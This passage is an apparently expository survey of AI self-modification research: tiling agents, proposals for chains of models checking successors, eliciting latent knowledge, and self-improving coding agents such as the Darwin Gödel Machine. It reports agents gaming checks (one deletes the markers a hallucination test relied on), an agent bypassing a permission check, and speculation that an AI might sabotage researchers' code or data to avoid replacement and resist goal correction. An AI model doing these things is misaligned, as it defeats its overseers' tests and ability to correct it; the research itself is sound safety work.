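≤ value of (best action now, later self's own choice)
= value of (best action now).

In other words, the agent gains nothing by forcing its later self to do x, because the later self will choose at least as well without interference.

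The last assumption is necessary because an agent that decides one thing at a time can get stuck in a bad habit. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected payoff each time. The agent would benefit from a modification that made it press green.

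Demski and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the agent knows the value of its later self's choice without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that an agent that underestimates this value by some amount, such as $3, may prefer a self-modification for an apparent gain of up to that amount. For the agent to stop wanting such changes, its errors have to shrink towards zero as it learns, for every available modification.

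The theorem also covers only changes to a single later decision. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot learn from experience how good such changes are.

In this model, a way of choosing persists, along with the utility function and prior beliefs it depends on. The theorem does not cover a system whose goals change as it learns. Demski hopes to extend tiling to agents that are uncertain about their values and to agents with different ontologies, but describes the ideas about ontologies as murky and speculative.

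One reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested the easier target of keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the rest of the system improve. Demski replied that designers who do not understand the algorithm cannot rule out that training will produce agents inside it with their own views about self-improvement.

### How trust differs from comprehension

The LessWrong article *Tiling Agents* describes trust between logical agents as the ability to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true. Demski and colleagues define trust only in terms of preferences, which an agent can have with or without understanding what it trusts. The name-searching program might prefer not to alter a neural network that had never made an error, and so trust it without knowing how it works. The program might also understand a successor perfectly but distrust it because the code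 shows that the successor would obey forbidden commands.

Still, the main theorem requires the agent to understand what its later self is trying to achieve and the rule by which it chooses. Deep Blue's programmers had this kind of knowledge about their program, and an agent that has it may need little further detail. A rule requiring agents to understand their smarter successors would have to accept this kind of account, since nothing more specific is available.

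Yet the theorem would not help a gate judge an improvement. It gives the agent a reason to leave its later self alone, and the agents in the model have little to improve because they find the action with the highest expected utility instantly. A real program takes time to search, so it can benefit from a change such as switching to binary search, and it has to compare its present self with a successor that works differently.

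### Whether an agent would follow the rule unasked

Even without a gate, an agent that cared about its goals might refuse changes whose effects it could not foresee. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent they call realistic is harmless. It foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function, so it needs no gate. In their proof, if a new policy would act worse after something the agent might observe next, the expected loss lowers the value of switching, so the agent does not switch. Any policy it does adopt is as good as the old one by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies to the next change.

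Agents that lack either feature behave very differently. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future by the utility function it will have at the time. Such an agent gets the highest possible score by giving itself a utility function that always equals 1, whatever happens in the world. An ignorant agent does not take the effects of self-modification into account, so it gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify it. It can therefore damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock.

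Even the realistic agent's protection has gaps. The theorem covers only the situations the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may respond terribly to situations it should never reach, which would matter if a fault or an intruder put it in one. The theorem also does not stop the chess agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that changes what the agent observes and not its utility function.

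A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers wanted. If they built it to explore, it may stop, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. If they built it to revise its utility function as it learns what people value, it will want to stop learning, because every revision is a loss as measured by its current utility function.

All of this assumes an agent that knows exactly which of its actions will modify it and what each will lead to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that most AI systems that cannot check how an improvement would affect their goals would decide against it. Salib reasons that a more capable system threatens its creator, whether a person or an AI, because greater capability does not bring any particular goal with it, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and protect itself.

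An AI that copies its goal into its successor can create a rival. If the original wants to make as many paper clips as it can, a more capable successor with a copy of that goal will want to make the clips itself and will compete with the original for metal.

The original could instead train its successor on the same reward formula it was trained on. But a trained system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key earned more reward. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all before opening the last chest.

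In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the original would still regard it as a failure. To pass on its real goals, the original would have to find them among its billions of weights. Salib expects this to be about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

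Salib also argues that an AI will probably recognise this danger before it can improve itself, since most people can follow the argument but far fewer can advance the state of the art in AI. Nobody has yet solved alignment, and Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. They would in effect adopt the comprehension rule out of self-interest, refusing any improvement whose effect on their goals they could not check.

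But such an AI could make improvements that it can check. Salib accepts that moving to faster hardware would carry relatively little risk, though a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same, such as switching to binary search on a sorted list without repeated names. The argument is strongest against retraining, where the effect on goals is hardest to see. An AI that avoided retraining could still improve its code and tools in small, well-understood steps, although many such steps might together change what it pursues.

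An AI might also carelessly improve itself before it recognises the danger. Salib thinks this is possible but unlikely, because deliberate self-improvement seems to require everything needed to recognise the danger, and more. Gao and colleagues' tests of language-model agents are evidence against this view, since almost half of the updates accepted for a higher test score made the agents worse. The experimenters chose the test, so the result does not show what the agents would have preferred, but it does show that an agent can change itself without first working out what the change will do.

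Recognising a danger doesn't always lead to caution either. People understand the risks of advanced AI and continue to build it, which Salib attributes partly to competition. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate better because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. But if an AI expects its developer to replace it soon, it gains little by refusing to improve itself unless it can also stop the developer. Salib thinks it might try, for instance by adding bugs to researchers' code or spoiling their data.

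An AI that followed the rule for this reason would also resist people who tried to correct its goals, as a realistic agent would. So a designer cannot treat an agent's refusal to change itself as evidence that it is safe.

If an agent would not follow the rule on its own, its designers have to impose it, and the agent may then look for ways to remove it. Demski describes such designers as effectively in a fight with their own system. *Seeking Collaborators* recommends building precautions that the system can be shown to keep by choice, even when nobody plans to let it modify itself.

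## A chain of models built from gradually harder concepts

The agents in the tiling proofs describe the world in the same terms as their successors, but a real successor may use different terms. If a program represents a diamond as a solid object and its successor represents only atoms, the program has to identify the diamond among the atoms before it can judge whether the successor would protect it.

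In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (April 2025), Q Home, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a series of AI models in which each model may use slightly harder concepts than the last. People would check the simplest models themselves, and each model would then check the next.

### Which concepts count as easy

A variable is anything that can change, such as the position of a chair. The principle in the title is that people, by default, care only about variables they could easily influence or comprehend. They can have this ability without knowing it. For example, prehistoric people could easily change the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, because all stone knives are made of them.

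Q Home bases the argument for the principle on how values develop. People could not have come to value something they had no way to influence or understand, and new values grow out of older ones. For instance, someone may care about a subtle form of fairness because it resembles a simpler form.

To rank variables, designers would choose a few properties that make things easy to comprehend. A green ball is easy to follow if it moves slowly and smoothly, doesn't jump from place to place, and has few separate parts. Designers would rank actions in the same way, and a variable would count as easy to influence if it changes along with easy actions. By these standards a chair is easier than a fly, which is small and fast. It is also easier than the Empire State Building, which is too big to move or to see in detail. For diamonds, the ranking runs from what people are most likely to care about to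 what they are least likely to care about:

- images of diamonds, and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds
- individual atoms inside a diamond, which are very small
- particles of light bouncing off a diamond, which are very fast
- quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and other atoms, which follow a logic unlike that of everyday objects.

A reader called Davidmanheim objected that people have pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home replied that comprehending a thing means knowing how it behaves under normal circumstances. In this sense, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up a spear because he knows how spears behave. This answers the food example, but a more capable successor is likely to create abnormal circumstances. The caveman could not use what he knows about spears to predict what would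 happen to one in a blast furnace.

### How each model checks the next

Let V₁ be the easiest class of variables, V₂ the next easiest, and Vₙ the hardest that people find at all intuitive. Q Home expects no empty classes and no sudden jumps in difficulty. Designers would first search for a model of the world, M₁, that uses only variables in V₁. They would then look for an M₂ that uses V₂ and predicts the world better, and continue up to Mₙ. Harder variables are less restricted, so they can capture more of what happens. The models would treat anything beyond Vₙ as noise. They would still have to predict it, but its inner workings don't matter to people.

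A model must also not seek reward by manipulating variables harder than its own. Q Home imagines a robot that has to pile up stones and is rewarded based on what some cameras show. Moving stones involves only easy variables, such as the stones' positions, while hacking the cameras involves much harder ones. Q Home argues that a robot limited to the easy variables cannot cheat if its designers were minimally competent in choosing the objective and its surroundings are fairly stable. If someone else hacked the cameras, moving real stones would suddenly stop affecting the reward, and the robot could report this.

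Another reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that what is easy depends on the available technology. If people want pink cars, using paint seems much easier than tricking people into seeing pink. But paint comes from an elaborate industry, and an AI that started with no technology might learn to manipulate people before it could rebuild that industry. Q Home answered that if a technology is easier to comprehend than manipulating people and only needs more resources, people could let the AI use them. If the technology is equally hard to comprehend, as making paint might be, Q Home said the AI should either not build it or keep the complicated parts almost completely isolated from people. This answer relies only on comprehension, which Steiner also doubted, because a concept that is simple in an AI's internal language may be complicated in a person's. Q Home thinks that people and AIs share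 many scales of difficulty and that designers could use any of them.

People can verify the first few models directly. After that, each model has to judge a successor that uses concepts it lacks. Q Home claims that it can do so without following the details, and compares it to a patient who knows nothing about how the body works. A doctor might tell this patient:

- that something incomprehensible could kill them
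- that changing something incomprehensible is necessary to keep them alive
- that the doctor wants to change something incomprehensible in their body and hasn't considered whether this is necessary.

The patient can't follow the medicine but still learns everything that matters to them. From the last statement, for example, they learn that the doctor doesn't respect their values. The doctor can also interpret what the patient says. If the patient reports that something inside their body keeps moving from one hand to the other, the doctor can say whether anything known to science fits, or whether looking for it would cost too much.

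The patient's position depends on the doctor's honesty. A model in the chain is supposed to need no such trust, because an automatic procedure would extract the same information from its successor. Q Home illustrates this with the task of protecting a diamond:

1. Model Mₖ cares about a diamond, which it treats as a basic solid object. Model Mₖ₊₁ describes the world as clouds of atoms.
2. The procedure finds the object in Mₖ₊₁'s description that corresponds to the diamond.
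3. Mₖ can then tell which of Mₖ₊₁'s plans would preserve the diamond, and whether anything strange that a plan does to the diamond is necessary for preserving it.

The method depends on step 2, where the procedure has to match the diamond with the arrangement of its carbon atoms. If it matched the diamond with the atoms regardless of their arrangement, a plan to burn the diamond would pass the check, because every atom would survive in the resulting carbon dioxide. Mₖ cannot correct a wrong match, since it has no concept of atoms. Q Home expects the check for necessity in step 3 to be hard and thinks it may take another insight.

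Q Home also describes building such a chain from the top down. Designers would clone Einstein, simplify the clone's brain a little, and repeat this with each clone until they reached a village idiot. They would discard any clone that believed in things that don't exist, or in things that would take the cleverer version too much work to verify. If no one in the chain can deceive the next person down, Einstein cannot deceive the village idiot.

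### Turning the chain into a rule for self-modification

In the post, models check other models but don't modify themselves. The scheme becomes a version of the comprehension rule if each model instead modifies itself into the next. Mₖ would then be the current version and Mₖ₊₁ the proposed successor, and the gate would accept the change only if Mₖ could tell how Mₖ₊₁'s plans would affect what Mₖ values.

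This requires less understanding than the name-searching program had of binary search, since Mₖ could not describe how its successor works. In one respect it requires more than Deep Blue's programmers needed. Winning meant the same thing to them as it did in their program, but Mₖ has to identify what its goal has become in a description of the world that it cannot read.

The ranking would limit each change to the next class of variables, which would also limit the number of changes, as in the descent from T₃ to T₀. But each successor in Q Home's chain, up to Mₙ, has richer concepts instead of a weaker theory. An agent at Mₙ could still improve by combining its concepts in new ways, but under the rule it could not acquire harder ones.

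In the post, Mₖ exists alongside Mₖ₊₁ and can examine its plans as they arise, but an agent that turns into Mₖ₊₁ has to either judge its successor's plans before they are made or keep a copy of its old self to review them. The successor would also have to keep using concepts from the ranking, although *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* includes conceptual schemes among the things that deep change tends to sweep away. The gate would therefore have to reject any change that let the successor form concepts in another way.

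That restriction is also the main drawback of the proposal. Q Home assumes the AI builds its concepts in a special language that makes their difficulty measurable. Neural networks form their own concepts as they learn, and Q Home does not know how to apply the idea directly to them. The last model would have at least human-level intelligence and could know things people do not, but it could not be arbitrarily smarter than they are. A reader, plex, admired the idea but thought the restriction would probably limit an AI's power a lot. Q Home accepts these limits because the aim is an AI that carries out particular tasks, such as protecting people from being killed or brainwashed. Q Home does not present the procedure as practical.

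### The sequence of reporters

Q Home's chain resembles an earlier proposal for getting an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that a diamond appeared safe after a thief had taken it. The model might represent the theft internally even though nobody watching the video could see it.

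A second model, the reporter, would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents. But training might produce a reporter that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Both reporters give the same answers when people can see what happened, so comparing a reporter's answers with people's answers in those cases cannot show which one training produced.

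Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel suggested training a sequence of gradually more complex predictors, M₁ to M_N, with a reporter for each, R₁ to R_N. Training would favor small differences between consecutive reporters.

The first predictor might be so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it. Suppose turning an honest reporter into one that imitates people always takes at least 1,000 new lines of code. If each predictor differs so little from the last that updating the honest reporter takes only ten lines, training that favors small changes to the reporter will keep it honest.

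The Alignment Research Center answered with a counterexample based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. One predictor could calculate every cell, while another could track gliders and their collisions. There may be no intermediate method between these two.

A predictor can still move gradually from one method to the other by averaging their predictions, with the glider method's weight starting near zero. But as soon as the predictor uses gliders at all, an honest reporter needs a complete second translator. If that translator takes 5,000 lines and imitating people takes 1,000, training will favor imitation for whatever the predictor represents as gliders. The reporter could then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

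A predictor might instead use gliders in some regions and cells in others, and translate between them for its own predictions. An honest reporter could then reuse that translator. But the organization could easily imagine cases where the predictor would gain more by improving the new method until it replaced the old one.

A gate for self-modification could fail in the same way, because a series of small changes in what a system does can include a sudden change in how it represents the world. Q Home believes the principle could be used to prove that designers can prevent such fundamental differences between predictors, since the ranking has no gaps. Yet the diamond example seems to contain one. One model treats the diamond as a basic object, the next represents only clouds of atoms, and the post describes no model in between. The matching procedure has to bridge that gap, however finely the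 designers divide the ranking.

A proposal by Sam Marks, which also won a prize, would penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. It shows how hard it is to say what counts as a small change. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while one that imitates people switches to answering that the diamond is safe.

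The penalty works only if similar states of the world look similar inside the predictor. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Q Home would use the properties behind the ranking to define which changes are small. This might work for a predictor written in the special language, but one that learns freely could still store its knowledge as sentences.

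### TsviBT's objection that concepts can return in disguise

TsviBT questioned the proposal at length in the comments, objecting among other things that it is hard to tell which concepts an AI is using when it acts. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), on TsviBT's blog, explains why. A conceptual Doppelgänger serves some of the same functions as another concept in a mind without any obvious connection to it. For example, a mind that never uses its concept of a coffee cup may still think about coffee cups by calculating how to move objects of a certain shape and density.

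People can have two separate concepts of the same thing too. They had separate ideas of the morning star and the evening star before anyone realized that the two are the same object. An organization may describe a problem one way in press conferences and think about it another way when making decisions.

If designers punish a mind for thinking about a concept, it will tend to find the nearest substitute they have not blocked, because it still needs to understand the world. The substitute may be spread across many other skills or rebuilt each time the mind needs it. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) adds that parts of a mind that are unavailable to the rest of it tend to be unavailable to observers too.

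In the stone-piling example, the robot might discover that placing a shiny stone in a certain spot increases its reward, because the reflection makes the pile look bigger on camera. It would exploit the camera using only its concepts of stones and positions.

Q Home considers a similar case in video games, where a series of individually innocent moves can trigger a glitch. A model limited to easy concepts could not explain the glitch, and that failure would serve as a warning. But such a model will often fail to explain harmless events too, so the warning would have to stand out from many false alarms.

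Q Home replied to TsviBT that harmful Doppelgängers are impossible if the AI thinks only in the special language and concepts below a certain difficulty cannot be used to complete a task in a strange way. The second condition is disputed. The first may be hard to enforce, because a general-purpose language can usually imitate others. For example, a programmer can use simple instructions to build an interpreter for a different programming language. So the measure of difficulty would have to detect complexity in how an AI combines its concepts, as well as in the concepts themselves.

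TsviBT also noted that forbidding concepts without using them is especially difficult. For instance, Q Home wants the AI to avoid subliminal effects on people's minds, but does not rely on any AI that understands them. The ranking is supposed to exclude those effects because they are hard to comprehend.

### Whether the language hides the whole problem

TsviBT objected more broadly that the scheme risks being a shell game. Each simple AI is supposed to know whether a more complex AI's plans are good, yet the more complex AI is useful only because it knows things the simple one does not. TsviBT argued that requiring an AI both to form its concepts in a special language and to be useful is almost a restatement of the whole alignment problem.

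Q Home largely agreed that defining a safe and useful language restates the problem, but said that the post also provides a principle for constructing the language and reasons to think it would be enough. In the diamond example, the automatic match lets the simpler model evaluate plans that rely on knowledge it lacks. Q Home acknowledged that without the principle, this step would only restate the older problem of finding what a person's concepts refer to in an AI's description of the world. TsviBT's objection therefore stands until someone shows how the ranking produces the match. Q Home has given a reason to look for a method, because anything people care about should behave in fairly simple ways, but has not supplied one.

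They also disagreed about what the chain should protect. TsviBT thinks human values are provisional and can refer to things that people do not yet understand. For example, someone who values a friend values a mind that they will never fully comprehend and that can always surprise them. Q Home compared the friend to a game's random number generator. A player can't comprehend why it produces a particular number but can still want the game to keep the same generator. Similarly, a person can care about comprehensible properties of a friend they can't comprehend as a whole.

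TsviBT replied that this describes only how people carry out their values over short periods. If so, the first model could pass on what people can identify today and still lose what they would have come to care about later. Q Home told another reader with a similar worry that the principle has to hold only for current values, and that these should be enough to define an AI that accepts correction and does not harm people. TsviBT did not see why current values would be enough, and the two did not reach agreement.

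### What remains to be proved

No step of the checking process has a proof, and Q Home says that a proof would require formalizing the whole idea. Q Home has not settled on the list of properties or on a way to combine them into one ranking. Q Home reports doing conceptual research without mathematical or programming skills. As of February 2026, Q Home had published no later post on the proposal.

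One reader, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, suggested using the Kolmogorov structure function, which measures how closely a description of limited complexity can fit some data. Q Home thought the function might help measure difficulty but not match concepts. Given a long video of dogs, it might favor a program that simulates atoms, but it would not show which atoms make up the dogs. Q Home instead proposes restricting programs to structures that resemble simple patterns in the video, so that the dogs would be easy to find.

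A toy world in Q Home's earlier post, *Half-baked idea*, could provide a first test. It is a video game where everything is made of small balls. The player wants to push boxes to a certain place, while a random number generator keeps swapping individual balls. Q Home expects an AI to work out that the player cares about boxes, because the player can control them with ordinary movements far more easily than single balls or particles of light. An experimenter could give a program only the screen and the controls, and see whether it picks out the boxes.

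A commenter on that post warned that an AI might find the chosen properties in unintended places, such as atoms or individual cells. The commenter added that experiments in simple worlds often let researchers cheat on this problem and forget that they have done so.

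## Coding agents that accept changes to themselves on test scores

Q Home's chain is only a proposal, but several research groups have built programs that rewrite themselves. Most are coding agents, which use a language model to read, write and run code, and can edit their own source code as they would any other program. Luo, Bai and colleagues note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) that these agents check each new version with executable tests.

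*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows a change to an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and other code around its language model) only if validation tests give enough evidence that the successor will earn a higher average reward on its users' tasks. Like a Gödel machine, the agent doesn't have to predict what its successor will do on any particular task.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

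In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

The first agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a small Python program around it. The program has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The model's weights never change, but the agent may rewrite any of its Python code, including its prompts and tools. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats four steps 80 times:

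1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studies a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The chance of picking an agent in step 1 is proportional to

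w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solved only 20 percent. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has not yet explored.

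In step 2, o1, a model outside the agent, reads the parent's code, the record of the parent's failed attempt and the tests it failed, then writes a request for a feature to build. The request does not have to include a prediction of how the child will behave.

Testing in step 4 happens in stages to save money. Each child first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. The children that can still edit code (51.3 percent) attempt another 50, and only the strongest go on to 140 more. A child that scores below its parent still joins the archive, so the score mainly determines how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent the researchers choose in the end. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, and a rule requiring a gain at every step would have excluded them.

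Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

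These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 percent of tasks, up from 14.2 percent. Its improvements included attempting a task several times and taking earlier attempts into account. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The scores date from May 2025, and later systems have far surpassed them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents compare their records on several tasks, or with those of an agent from another line of descent, before editing themselves. Changing only the code around a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent.

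The Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards limit what a bad change can do. Every agent runs in an isolated environment with time limits and may change only its own Python code. It cannot alter the archive's rules or how parents are chosen. The researchers monitored the agents and found no harmful behavior. They could trace every change through the archive, but nobody had to understand a change before it was added.

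### A perfect score without a solution

In another run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes made up results for tools it hadn't used. They scored each agent by checking its records for signs of this. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score of 2 without fixing the fault. It had removed the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another agent made real progress on the fault but scored 1.67.

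The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The new version no longer wrote the markers, which was easy to understand. Anyone who knew what the markers were for could have rejected the change from that description alone. The agent may not have known their purpose, because it could not see the scoring code.

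A fixed test can also favor a harmful change that nobody intended as a trick. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, completes its task and saves the method as a reusable skill. If the test rewards finished tasks and doesn't check permissions, it will keep selecting versions with this skill.

### Good scores and weak descendants

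Even a score that hasn't been gamed may poorly predict how well an agent's descendants will perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores used to choose which agents to modify with the best result among each agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as letting its best-scoring version make the next change, the correlation was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot.

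Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Their measure is the fraction of tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. If one agent passes 5 and its two children pass 3 and 4, its clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40 percent. If another agent passes only 4 but its children pass 6 and 7, its clade has passed 17 of 30, or 57 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to continue from the second agent, even though the first scored higher. The measure correlated with the best descendant's result at 0.778 and 0.626, after the researchers excluded the branch that would have revealed that result.

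The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and reached 56.7 percent in 517 hours of processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent in 1,231 hours. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5 percent in 347 hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1 percent in 2,385 hours.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use no resources, knowing exactly how well each clade will perform would be enough to make the Gödel machine's choices. Their system has to estimate this from existing descendants. A gate that must decide before a change takes effect can't do the same, because the new version has no descendants yet, so it would need another way to predict how that version will change itself.

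### Agents that edit their own method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for requesting improvements is fixed and designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure inside the program that the agent may edit. A hyperagent has one part that performs tasks and another that modifies both parts.

It did about as well as the original system on Polyglot, reaching 26.7 percent. Outside coding, its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71 percent, although part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The researchers then tested whether the method of improvement had itself improved by moving the modifying part to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best agent it produced scored 62 percentage points higher than the starting agent,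 while the original modifying part typically produced no gain.

The hyperagents had added tools for tracking performance and a memory for explanations and plans. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that a version that predicted paper decisions had become far too lenient, accepting 94 percent of papers, because an earlier change had "over-corrected". It then set a target for the next version of 62 to 64 percent accuracy, with 55 to 65 percent of papers rejected. These notes guided later edits, so they meet Koch's condition for reflexive modification. But the agent's entry into the archive did not depend on whether its explanation was right or it met its target.

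*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, someone has to check the earlier guarantees again. In the main hyperagent experiments, the agents could not change how parents were chosen or how scoring worked. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them.

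### Failures that later versions inherit

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how long a failure lasts once a self-improving system has adopted it. The study started with correct programs that check permissions, for instance before opening a file or publishing something for a user. Language models edited these programs repeatedly, often to make them use fewer resources. In each generation a model proposed two new versions, and tests decided whether either could replace the current one. The study recorded separately whether a program did anything unauthorized and whether it finished the work it was allowed to do, so a program could not succeed by refusing everything.

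A program can do less work by remembering a permission and checking it again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the tests. After four generations, the researchers introduced new rules under which, for example, a permission could depend on a grant held elsewhere. If that grant was withdrawn without changing the token's version number, the program would keep using the remembered permission. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. The original programs, which checked every request in full, all remained correct.

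The researchers then ran 48 histories using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When they ranked programs by old test scores, the system kept an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct one. When they retested the archive under the new rules, no history ended with a program that was unsafe on the main tests. On new combinations of events, 3 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

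Retesting did not help when the system kept a failed program because it had no better one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of these attempts, both proposed repairs failed the tests. All 14 remained unsafe if the system kept the current program, but became safe if it went back to the original. Wrongly rejecting a change is therefore safer than wrongly accepting one only while the current version still works.

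Safety also depended on which program the model edited. In a comparison using three other models, six generations of editing the failed version left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe, while editing the original left one. The size of the difference varied between models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar precaution for an agent that edits its own harness. If the current version cannot repair itself, earlier versions try, with a limit of three repair sessions.

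These precautions still allowed useful changes. In a larger experiment, the programs that were fully tested, or restored to a version that passed current tests, all ended up fully correct and cost over 43 percent less to run, not counting the cost of testing. The setting was favorable because the original programs were correct and people supplied the rules.

The remembered permission was safe only while withdrawing a permission always changed the version number. Binary search also depends on an assumption, that the list is sorted. A gate that made the current version write down such assumptions would have shown which programs to recheck when the new rules were introduced, though it could not have predicted those rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler record of which rules each test result was based on.

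### An illustration: testing the agent's predictions

A gate could use tests to measure how well an agent understands a proposed change, as well as how well its successor performs. In a hypothetical design, someone other than the agent chooses 20 tests that the agent has not seen run. The current agent reads the proposed change and writes down what it predicts its successor will do on each test. The gate then runs the successor in an isolated copy and rejects the change if more than 3 predictions are wrong.

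Suppose an agent proposes to replace its file-editing tool, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The new tool replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. In 20 tests, the passage occurs once in 12, several times in 5, and not at all in 3, so the agent predicts 12 successful edits and 8 errors. One of the 12 edits fails because the file contains a tab where the agent expected spaces. The other 19 predictions are correct, so the gate accepts the change. When the real agent made this change, it did something similar by writing five tests of what the new tool should do, but the archive's rule did not depend on them.

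Next, the agent proposes making several attempts at each coding task and letting a language model choose the best. It predicts that its successor will solve 14 of 20 tasks and fail 6, but 5 of the expected successes fail and 2 of the expected failures succeed. Only 13 of the 20 predictions are correct, so the gate rejects the change. The successor solves 11 tasks, so if the current agent solves 8, the gate has rejected an improvement.

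With only 20 tests, luck matters too. If each prediction is 90 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, the gate refuses the change about 13 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the gate still accepts the change about 11 percent of the time, and an agent that submits ten such changes has about a two in three chance of getting at least one through.

Existing agents would find the gate hard to pass. In *VERSE* (2026), an agent that edits harnesses names the failing tasks it expects each edit to fix, and only one in ten of these tasks passed in the next training run. Its edits fixed 148 validation tasks but broke 134 others. The gate needs to use tasks on which the two versions are likely to differ, because otherwise an agent could score well mostly by predicting that nothing would change.

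An agent can also understand the cause of a problem without correctly predicting individual results. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that realized the tests it was adding to its work interfered with the grader's tests. Its edit fixed only one of the five tasks the agent predicted it would fix, yet the overall score rose from 10.0 to 62.5. A gate that judged the edit by those five predictions would have rejected it, even though the agent's main explanation was right.

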